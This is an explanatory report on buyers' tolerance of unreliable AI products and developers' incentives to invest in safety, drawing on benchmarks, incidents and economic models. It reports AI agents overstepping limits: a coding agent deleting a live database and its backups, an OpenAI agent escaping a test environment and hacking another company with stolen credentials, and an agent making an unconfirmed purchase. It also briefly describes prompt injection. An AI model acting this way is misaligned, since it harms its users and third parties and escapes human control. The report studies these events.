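# Buyers' acceptance of unreliable AI products and its effect on safety investment

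## What does it mean for buyers to accept unreliable AI?

Most AI products on sale today run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and summarise documents. Some work as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs without a person approving each step. Customers keep paying for these products even though all of them make mistakes, as their sellers admit.

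Buyer tolerance is buyers' willingness to keep paying for a product at its current defect rate. The defect rate is the number of faults per unit of output, such as wrong answers per question or security flaws per program. A reliable product consistently gives correct results in the use its seller advertises. Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power a developer uses, and the delays it accepts, to make failures rarer or less harmful. Buyer tolerance may weaken a developer's reason to make this investment. Whether it does depends on who gets hurt and why buyers put up with the faults.

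### From the developer to the people at the end of the chain

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic is the developer, the company that builds an AI model or product and sells access to it. Cursor's maker is a deployer because it builds another company's model into its own product. PocketOS is the user. The rental firms and their drivers are third parties because the agent could harm them, though they had neither bought it nor agreed to its terms. Drivers pay rental firms, rental firms pay PocketOS, PocketOS pays for Cursor, and Cursor's maker pays Anthropic to use the model.

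Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent was doing a routine task that April in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it ran into a login mismatch. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. PocketOS's only other copy was three months old, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, so rental firms began rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. TechRound reported that when drivers arrived to collect cars, staff could not match them to a reservation. Railway recovered the data within half an hour of its chief executive speaking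 to PocketOS, but the disruption had already lasted more than a day.

No company in this chain had all the relevant information beforehand. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is normal. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Deployers adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developers. Users know that setting best but may never hear of the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. The PocketOS loss required an agent that acted without asking, an access token with wider powers than its owner realised, and a host that kept backups on the same volume as the original data. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Railway more than the agent. Railway's chief executive pointed to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that could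 do anything. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) argues that AI supply chains generally lack the separations and redundancies that let companies trace and isolate failures.

Which company has a reason to spend on safety depends on who is blamed for the AI's mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, the developer bears no direct loss, and the mistake affects it only through the fee the agency is willing to pay for access.

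The EU's AI Act uses different names for these roles. It calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses a system a "deployer". It also mentions "affected persons", but they do not count as actors under the Act, according to RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator.

### Kinds of failure, and who bears them

The PocketOS deletion was a harmful action by an agent. AI products also fail in less dramatic ways:

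- A hallucination is a false answer that the product states with confidence. A shop's chatbot, for instance, quotes a refund policy that does not exist. Courts, regulators and insurers have begun to make businesses pay for such inventions, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reported.
- Inconsistent results are different outcomes from the same request: an agent files an expense claim correctly on Monday and files an identical one wrongly on Tuesday. Agents are prone to this because they choose their own means to a goal, and Reed and colleagues warn that their behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate.
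- A security flaw gives an attacker a way in. In prompt injection, for example, text hidden in an email causes an AI assistant to forward its owner's files. Meta warned its investors about prompt injection in January 2026, in a filing that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, quote.

The same type of failure can hurt different people, depending on whether the buyer catches it. A careful buyer who catches a hallucination loses a few minutes to checking, but a hallucination the buyer misses may harm a client or a patient.

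Allmendinger and colleagues offer some evidence on which harms companies treat as their own problem. For 1,901 recorded AI incidents, they checked what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, before and after each one. Companies must warn of any risk that a reasonable investor would think important, so the filings roughly indicate which harms companies expect to pay for. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks) and 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one case where the filings did not cover the risk, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The study has a real weakness here because it measures what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. It also leaves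 out companies that did not file with the Commission, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the sale an externality. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to hack into Hugging Face, another AI company. In such a case the hacked company pays for the cleanup, according to *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026). Buyer tolerance had no direct part in this, because OpenAI was testing the system and there was no sale that a customer could have refused.

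Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make the company that created such a cost pay for it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, seeking civil penalties, changes to the company's practices, and the surrender of any profits from practices the state considers risky. These remedies could make carelessness expensive for OpenAI without repaying Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

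### What safety investment can aim at

Some safety investment makes the product work for its buyer. For example, the developer might collect better training data on booking rules or have the agent ask before it deletes anything. The buyer gets nearly all of the benefit, so they have a reason to pay for it.

Buyers' interest in securing the product against attackers is more mixed. A hijacked assistant can leak the buyer's own files, which any buyer would pay to prevent. It can also leak the files of the buyer's clients, or give the attacker a base for breaking into a stranger's network, and the buyer has less interest in preventing those harms.

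A developer can also spend money to prevent harm to third parties, for instance by isolating test agents more strictly or making its model harder to use for fraud. Buyers have little reason of their own to pay for this. Allmendinger and colleagues note that when criminals run scam advertisements with faked video on Facebook, the victims bear the loss and the company rarely does.

The most extreme harm that this third kind of spending addresses is catastrophe, including loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, said that the systems of that time posed no immediate risk of losing control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of such a loss remained uncertain. A catastrophe would harm a buyer along with everyone else, but one firm's choice of chatbot hardly changes the odds, so the firm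 gains almost nothing by paying more for a safer one. The firm also cannot learn about this risk from experience, as it can with wrong answers.

These kinds of spending overlap. Training that keeps an agent within its instructions protects both the buyer's database and other people's servers. One of the main points of dispute is how much protection third parties get as a by-product of what buyers pay for.

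### Why buyers go on paying

Continued sales look the same from outside whatever the reason for them, and at least three quite different situations produce them.

The buyer may know the defect rate and still find the product worth the money. Days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News that he would "absolutely use it every day" and that "you'd be stupid not to". This is reasonable if the time saved outweighs the harm from errors and the effort of checking for them. But accepting the defects doesn't show how the same buyer would respond to a better product. A firm may be content with a support chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong, and still drop it next month for one that gets one in forty wrong. Such a firm has both high tolerance and high demand sensitivity, which is how much sales or price change when the defect rate changes. A developer selling to firms like this has good reason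 to improve its product, even if they seem tolerant.

Or the buyer may not know the defect rate. Crane, in the same interview, said "I thought we were protected". According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS would never have stored the access token if it had known that the token could delete live data. Economists call quality hidden when the seller knows how good a product is and the buyer cannot check. The economist George Akerlof called the result a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones discount everyone's promises equally, so careful developers cannot charge for their care.

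How well this fits probably depends on the type of failure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the everyday reliability of consumer AI products is fairly visible, because hallucination tests are widely available and reviewers document coding errors at length. An office that uses a chatbot every day will also learn how often it is wrong, but it will not learn in the same way what an agent does on the one occasion in many thousands when it comes across an access token that lets it wipe a database.

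Finally, the buyer may have no better option. Every product on the market may have similar faults, or doing without AI may cost too much. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe companies that adopt AI to satisfy shareholders and keep up with competitors, without a matching incentive to make sure it is trustworthy. Buyers in this position may be unhappy, and if they can switch easily, the first developer to offer a clearly more reliable product stands to win many of them. If switching is expensive, or one company dominates the market, that developer has less to gain.

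A buyer's situation can differ from one fault to another. A law firm might know roughly how often its research tool invents cases, know nothing about the tool's security, and have no rival product to turn to for either problem. Better information would help with the security problem and more competition would help with the lack of choice, but neither would do much for a third party.

### The claim and its rival

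The claim examined here is that developers invest too little in safety because faulty products sell. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a version of it, arguing that the market rewards speed and user engagement and that the leading labs "do the minimum needed to avoid major safety setbacks". They wrote for the Digital Trust Council, and their diagnosis supports the remedy they propose, independent certification. Much of their support for the diagnosis comes from an analogy with social media, but they also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good, which suggests that most could not tell which companies those were.

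The rival view is that buyers reward reliability and developers compete on it. Its best-known advocates run Anthropic. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Her brother Dario, the chief executive, told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that safety work had helped the company build models that appeal to them. Both have a commercial interest in making this case. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei also complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said Anthropic's safety work makes it harder to bear. His two remarks are compatible if businesses pay for some of Anthropic's safety work but not the rest.

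Both of these views predict that faulty products sell, so sales of such products cannot decide between them. Falling error rates do not help much either, because errors may fall when a developer builds a more capable model for other reasons.

Better evidence would come from how buyers respond when one product becomes more or less reliable than its competitors, or when its defect rate becomes public. If the claim is right, sales and prices will barely change. If the rival claim is right, customers will leave the worse product or pay more for the better one, and those with bargaining power will demand promises about accuracy in their contracts.

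It would also help to know what prompts a company to spend on safety. Crane's post about the deletion drew more than 6.8 million views, and within days Railway had changed its system to delay deletions. This supports the rival view, at least when a failure seriously harms a buyer and is very public, although Railway said that it already had improvements under way. Allmendinger and colleagues list other changes, which they attribute to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

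Evidence about one kind of harm does not carry over to the others. If hallucinations became rarer because businesses kept switching to the most accurate model, the rival view would be right about hallucinations. That would not show whether anyone is paying to keep a test agent out of another company's servers.

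## How often do AI products fail, and why do people keep buying them?

### Guessing on factual questions

A language model that lacks the answer to a question can decline to answer or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of how much models know and how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, asks each one 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. It then takes all the responses that were not correct and works out what share of them were wrong answers:

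guess rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The company calls this the hallucination rate. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

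A guess rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the formula leaves out the correct ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes the percentage of correct answers and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. The approximate split for each model follows from these figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Guess rate |
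|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Of these four models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. Argon was hardly ever wrong, but it failed to give a full answer to half the questions.

Someone who asks a chatbot everyday questions should see fewer errors than this. For the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting a customer's experience.

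Guess rates have changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones when the test was new. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The guess rate then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

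### Agents that succeed one day and fail the next

The buyer of an agent also needs to know whether it will do the same job properly every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, including Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

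Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were that they had succeeded. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, and so does one that fails all five times, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

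Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt. They coped well when a tool broke down, but many had trouble with slight changes of wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and the researchers suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

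Newer models did estimate their overall chance of success more accurately, though on GAIA they became no better at identifying which attempts had failed. They also broke the airline's rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The overall score excludes these violations because an average can hide a catastrophic failure by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

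Agents fail less often than they did two years ago because their accuracy rose substantially. Their reliability improved only slightly, but Rabanser and colleagues designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy. A firm that cares only about the number of failures has therefore gained more than one that needs to know in advance which jobs will fail. The study used just two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and predates the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

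The most important finding for buyers may be that the three developers' leading models were similarly reliable. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as a plateau across the industry. A company unhappy with one developer's agent would have found little improvement by switching to another's.

### News answers and the people who rely on them

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have tested AI assistants on the news. In the latest round, published in October 2025, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% contained invented details or outdated information. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The 20% figure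 is closest to what people usually mean by a wrong answer, since an answer with a bad source may still be true.

The BBC had published a smaller test of its own in February 2025. Comparing only the BBC's results from the two rounds, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants have probably improved further since, because both rounds came before GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

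Many people get news from these assistants anyway. One in five Britons now do so, according to a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, the figure was 10% of respondents and growing (cited in Advanced Television, 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*). Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The others are unlikely to notice when a source doesn't support the answer.

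A mistaken news summary usually does the reader little harm. It can do more harm to the person it misdescribes, or to a broadcaster it wrongly names as the source of a claim. The EBU has asked for concrete, enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Its member broadcasters cannot get this by switching to another assistant, because their audiences choose which one to use.

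OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Its users almost certainly know that AI makes mistakes. In Anthropic's global study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. But people can tell a researcher about this concern without giving up a product they find useful.

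### The buyer's calculation

A buyer can dislike errors and still come out ahead with a product that makes them. The average gain from using the product for one task is:

gain = V − C − e(1 − d)L

Here V is the value of the work saved, C is the cost of checking the result, e is the error rate, d is the share of errors the buyer catches, and L is the buyer's loss from each error they miss.

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to prepare routine client letters. Each letter saves $20 of work and costs $4 to check. Errors occur in 5% of letters, the checker catches 80% of them, and each missed error costs the firm $500. One letter in a hundred then goes out with an error, so missed errors cost an average of $5 per letter. The firm gains $20 − $4 − $5 = $11 on each letter. If nothing else changed, it would keep buying the AI product until the error rate reached 16%.

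Now suppose a missed error does $2,500 of damage in all, $2,000 of which falls on the firm's clients and the people they deal with. The average damage is $25 per letter, so the net result for everyone is $20 − $4 − $25 = −$9 per letter. The firm still gains $11 per letter because it bears only a fifth of the damage. With everyone's losses counted, the product is worth using only if its error rate is below 3.2%. Between 3.2% and 16%, the firm profits even though the product does more harm than good.

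In the same example, a developer that halved the error rate to 2.5% would save the firm $2.50 per letter and save other people $10. If the improvement cost the developer $6 per letter, it would be well worth making, but the firm would pay at most $2.50 for it.

Even when developers do make a product more reliable, buyers may respond by checking less. Checking is worth its $4 cost to this firm only while the error rate is above 1%. Just below that rate, the firm does better by sending letters unchecked, and almost one in a hundred goes out wrong. About the same share went out wrong when the product made five times as many errors and someone checked its work, so the firm saves the cost of checking but its clients are hardly any safer.

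Programmers routinely review a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, and Rabanser and colleagues say this has allowed such tools to spread despite their imperfect reliability. No one reviews a customer service chatbot's replies before they go out. At the original 5% error rate, the accounting firm would lose $5 on each letter it sent without checking. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

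Some AI agents have gone wrong after their makers judged them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

Differences in how much an error costs can also explain why people buy models with very different guess rates. In the Artificial Analysis test, Opus 5.5 gave about seven more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 12 more wrong ones. If each correct answer is worth $20, the extra seven are worth $140. If the user catches 80% of wrong answers, an average of 2.4 of the extra 12 get through. Leaving aside the price of the models, Opus is the better choice when a missed error costs less than about $58, and Carbon is better above that. A person settling an argument about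 football could sensibly choose Opus, while someone checking the dose of a medicine should prefer Carbon, which more often declines to answer instead of guessing.

### Do more reliable models earn more?

The evidence on prices is mixed. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and charge more for text that comes out of the model than for text that goes in. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what it was charging for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose guess rate was far higher. It then priced GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses more than GPT-6 Astra, 20% lower.

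Price and reliability moved together both times, but this proves little because so much else changed. GPT-6 Astra was also better than its predecessor at coding and long office projects, and customers may have been paying for those improvements. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher overall than GPT-6 Astra but was cheaper.

Comparing companies gives less support to the idea that reliability earns a premium. Google's standard price for both Gemini 4 models is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference shrinks or disappears when the cheaper model needs more tokens per job. On Artificial Analysis' tasks, Carbon cost $7.76 per task, compared with $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Opus 5.5. In October, Google also gave the selected users who had access a 50% launch discount. Its prices may therefore reflect an effort to win customers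 back, and they don't show what a cautious model could earn once anyone can buy it.

Buyers who choose a model by its overall ranking will barely notice the guess rate. Artificial Analysis gives the guess rate a weight of 5% in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, and gives accuracy on the same questions 10%. A model that cut its guess rate from 59% to 4% without changing in any other way would gain less than three points. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra, but it scored five points higher and took second place.

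Google still reduced guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's guess rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations among the main reasons for Argon's higher overall score. Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Opus 5.5, so greater knowledge alone cannot explain its low guess rate. Google appears to have worked on this deliberately, which fits the view that developers compete on reliability. Carbon, released a month later, guesses more than Argon but also answers ten more questions in a hundred correctly.

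Users do complain about unreliable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he wrote that the model can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with", and promised to make this a priority in upcoming releases. OpenAI evidently thinks users care about this, but it also expected them to accept the model in the meantime. The complaints don't show whether it lost any customers.

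### Can buyers tell a good product from a bad one?

The accounting firm could make its calculation because it knew the error rate. If it believed the rate was 5% when the true rate was 20%, it would expect to gain $11 per letter but would lose $4.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied how people choose when the quality of AI systems is hidden. Each of their 330 online participants made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a hotel review was fake, whether to approve a loan, and whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, for each correct decision. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, only 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right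 about 55% of the time.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well in tests and badly in use because of flaws in their training data. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw a rating of the training data and could therefore identify every lemon.

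In the case with six lemons, even imperfect scores made AI worth using. Without them, a participant who chose a system at random had a four in ten chance of getting a good one and would earn 13.5 coins on average, less than the 16.5 expected from working alone. With the scores, six systems looked good and four of them were, so choosing among those six would earn 19.5 coins on average.

Participants without the scores used AI too little when there were three lemons and too much when there were nine. After each decision they learned whether it had been correct, but this feedback improved their choices only slightly over the 30 rounds.

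Participants who saw the scores mostly avoided the lemons the scores exposed. With three or six lemons, they earned considerably more than participants who did not see the scores, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit was smaller with nine lemons, because the high-scoring systems then included three lemons and only one good system.

The scores didn't change how often people used AI, which means these users tolerated its errors about as much as before. The scores did change which systems they picked, because they became much more sensitive to differences between products.

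People who could identify every lemon still handed only about 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and they earned about a fifth less than they could have. Buyers can therefore be too cautious and reject a product that would serve them well, as well as accept a bad one.

Real buyers' choices differ from those in the experiment in several ways. Few products on sale are as bad as a system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time. The researchers replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so participants couldn't get to know a particular system the way an office gets to know a chatbot it uses for months. Participants also bore the full loss from a wrong decision, whereas the accounting firm left most of the damage to others.

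Professionals don't always do better. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopy specialists sensibly combined an AI system's advice with their own judgement. In another, radiologists made better decisions when the AI system's signal was certain but failed to adjust when it was uncertain. Another experiment found that people struggle to verify an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and that explanations can make this harder.

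The experiment kept prices and sellers fixed, so it cannot show whether disclosure would lead developers to build better products. Disclosure has had this effect in some other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner establishments and improved hygiene practices. Public report cards in healthcare also changed what providers did, but they led to some selection of patients by risk, which can make a provider's results look better even if treatment does not improve. AI developers can make their products look better more easily, by publicising the tests on which a model does well and saying little about its limitations.

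## In economic theory, does buyers' acceptance reduce safety investment?

### Buying a faulty product and paying for a better one

A developer deciding whether to make its product more reliable compares the cost of the work with the extra revenue it would bring in. That revenue depends on how much demand rises when reliability improves, which can differ between groups of buyers who are equally willing to accept an unreliable product.

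The table compares the accounting firm that uses AI to draft client letters with two other firms that face the same 5% error rate and spend the same amount on checking.

| Buyer | Work saved per letter | Loss from a missed error | Highest acceptable error rate | Value of halving errors, per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | $20 | $500 | 16% | $2.50 |
| Firm that saves more work | $40 | $500 | 36% | $2.50 |
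| Firm with less at stake | $20 | $200 | 40% | $1.00 |

The firm that saves more work and the firm with less at stake are almost equally tolerant of errors, but the first would pay two and a half times as much as the second for the same improvement. Tolerance therefore weakens the developer's incentive to improve the product when buyers accept errors because they lose little from them, but not when they accept errors because the product is so useful.

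Developers still have this incentive when they compete. A developer that halves its errors before its rivals do can charge up to $2.50 more. If its rivals halve their errors first, it has to cut its price by about as much or lose the customer.

The larger problem is harm to people other than the buyer. Halving the error rate is worth a total of $12.50 per letter to everyone affected, but the accounting firm will pay only for its own fifth of that. Much of the cost of an improvement comes up front, in research, training data and testing. If customers use the product for a million letters, the developer can recover at most $2.5 million from an improvement worth $12.5 million, so it will turn the improvement down if it costs $5 million. This would happen even if every buyer were perfectly informed and quick to switch.

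The developer may not collect even the $2.50. Economists have studied several reasons for this since the 1970s, each based on different assumptions about what buyers know and how they differ from one another.

### Buyers who cannot see the difference

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows a car's quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars with a quality of 1 or less. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. The same thing happens at every price, because the cars on offer are worth, on average, only three quarters of the price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

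The market for AI has not collapsed like this, and developers can improve their models, whereas Akerlof's owners cannot improve their cars. His point about incentives applies better to AI. He argued that when buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the sellers as a group. Suppose ten developers of equal size all have a 5% error rate and one of them halves it. The average falls to 4.75%, and the accounting firm will pay 25 cents more for any of the ten products. The developer that made the improvement gets a tenth of what it is worth to its customers, and each rival gets the same price rise without improving its product.

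The lemons argument depends on buyers being unable to tell the developers apart, so it is stronger for security flaws that no attacker has used yet than for everyday accuracy.

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, apply a related idea to AI. A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using it, such as a car repair. In their model, two developers each choose between a standard AI product and a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. Every user notices price and speed, but only some can recognise reliability. The others choose as if both products were equally reliable, though they still benefit if they happen to pick the more reliable one. The developer of the more reliable product can pay for certification, which increases the share of users who recognise its reliability.

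A developer's gain from reliability depends heavily on the share of users who recognise it. Suppose the reliable model saves each user $10 in errors, costs the user $1 in waiting and costs the developer $1 more to run. Each user prefers one of the two developers' products by up to $10, for reasons such as familiarity, and no certification exists. If 30% of users recognise reliability, a developer that switches to the reliable model gains about 34 cents per user in the market, before development costs. If all users recognise it, the gain is about $3.02.

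With 30% recognition, the reliable model would be worth about $3.61 per user to society. If it cost $2 per user to develop, no developer would build it, even though its benefit would exceed its cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Their formula would put the benefit at $4.13, which is too high because it treats all users as one average user. In fact the two groups choose differently, and more people end up with the product that suits them less. With the corrected figure, the trap still exists but covers a narrower range of development costs.

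Better information does not close the whole gap either. With full recognition, the reliable model is worth $4.89 per user to society but only $3.02 to its developer. The rival cuts its price in response, so users keep much of the benefit.

### One product for buyers with different stakes

A developer that charges everyone the same price can raise it only until its least keen customers leave. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that this distorts a monopoly's choice of quality, because the price reflects only what quality is worth to the marginal buyers, those about to give up the product.

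Suppose a monopoly sells its product to equal numbers of accounting firms and shops. Before paying for the product, the accounting firms gain $11 per letter. The shops use it for routine emails and gain only $6 per email, because an email saves them less work. The monopoly charges $6 per use to keep both groups. Halving the error rate is worth $2.50 to an accounting firm and $1 to a shop, because a missed error costs a shop $200. The monopoly can therefore raise its price by only $1 without losing the shops, although the average benefit to buyers is $1.75.

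The distortion can also increase investment in safety. Suppose the shops are replaced by clinics, which save $30 of work on each letter but lose $2,000 for each missed error. Like the shops, they gain only $6 at a 5% error rate, but halving that rate is worth $10 to them. The monopoly can then raise its price by $7.50 to $13.50, the most the accounting firms will pay. Buyers benefit from the improvement by an average of only $6.25, so the developer has more reason to make it than their benefit would justify.

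Developers therefore need to know why undecided buyers are staying away. A developer that hopes to win them over has a strong reason to invest in safety if fear of errors is keeping them away, but a weak one if they just have little use for the product, even if its existing customers care a lot about errors.

Selling several versions at different prices lets a developer charge keen buyers more. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, studied this for a monopoly whose goods can be copied and downgraded at no cost, such as software. The monopoly pays once, to create the best version, and then sells poorer versions of it to less keen buyers. The best quality for society is the level at which one more unit of quality costs as much as it is worth to all buyers combined. The monopoly invests less than this because it counts only the buyers of the top version, and values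 the improvement at what the least keen of them would pay. With the functions that Dall'Ara and Sartori use in their graphs, the monopoly's top quality works out at about 0.65, compared with a best level of 1, and about a fifth of buyers get a downgraded copy.

Competition makes the underinvestment worse in their model. Rivals drive the price of the second-best product down to zero, so the leader can charge only for the quality it offers beyond that product's. More buyers get an undamaged product, but its quality is lower. The result probably overstates the problem for AI, because AI companies pay for computing power each time a customer uses a model and cannot give the second-best product away for long. Still, it shows why more competitors need not increase investment in quality.

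### Reputation as a bond

Buyers who cannot check a product before buying it can still punish the seller afterwards by leaving. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that this threat prevents skimping on quality only if the future profits the seller would lose are worth more than the money it would save. The price must therefore be above the ordinary competitive price, so that the seller has such profits to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that this premium also repays the seller for building its reputation.

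The profit a developer must stand to lose before it will test properly depends on how quickly buyers notice poor testing. Suppose a developer can save $1 million a year by testing its product less, and discounts future profits at 10% a year. If customers notice after a year and leave for good, an annual profit of just over $100,000 from them is enough to make the reduced testing unprofitable. If they take five years to notice, the profit has to be about $610,000 a year. Customers may take years to notice security flaws and rare agent failures. A developer whose prices barely cover its costs has little profit to lose, however quickly customers notice.

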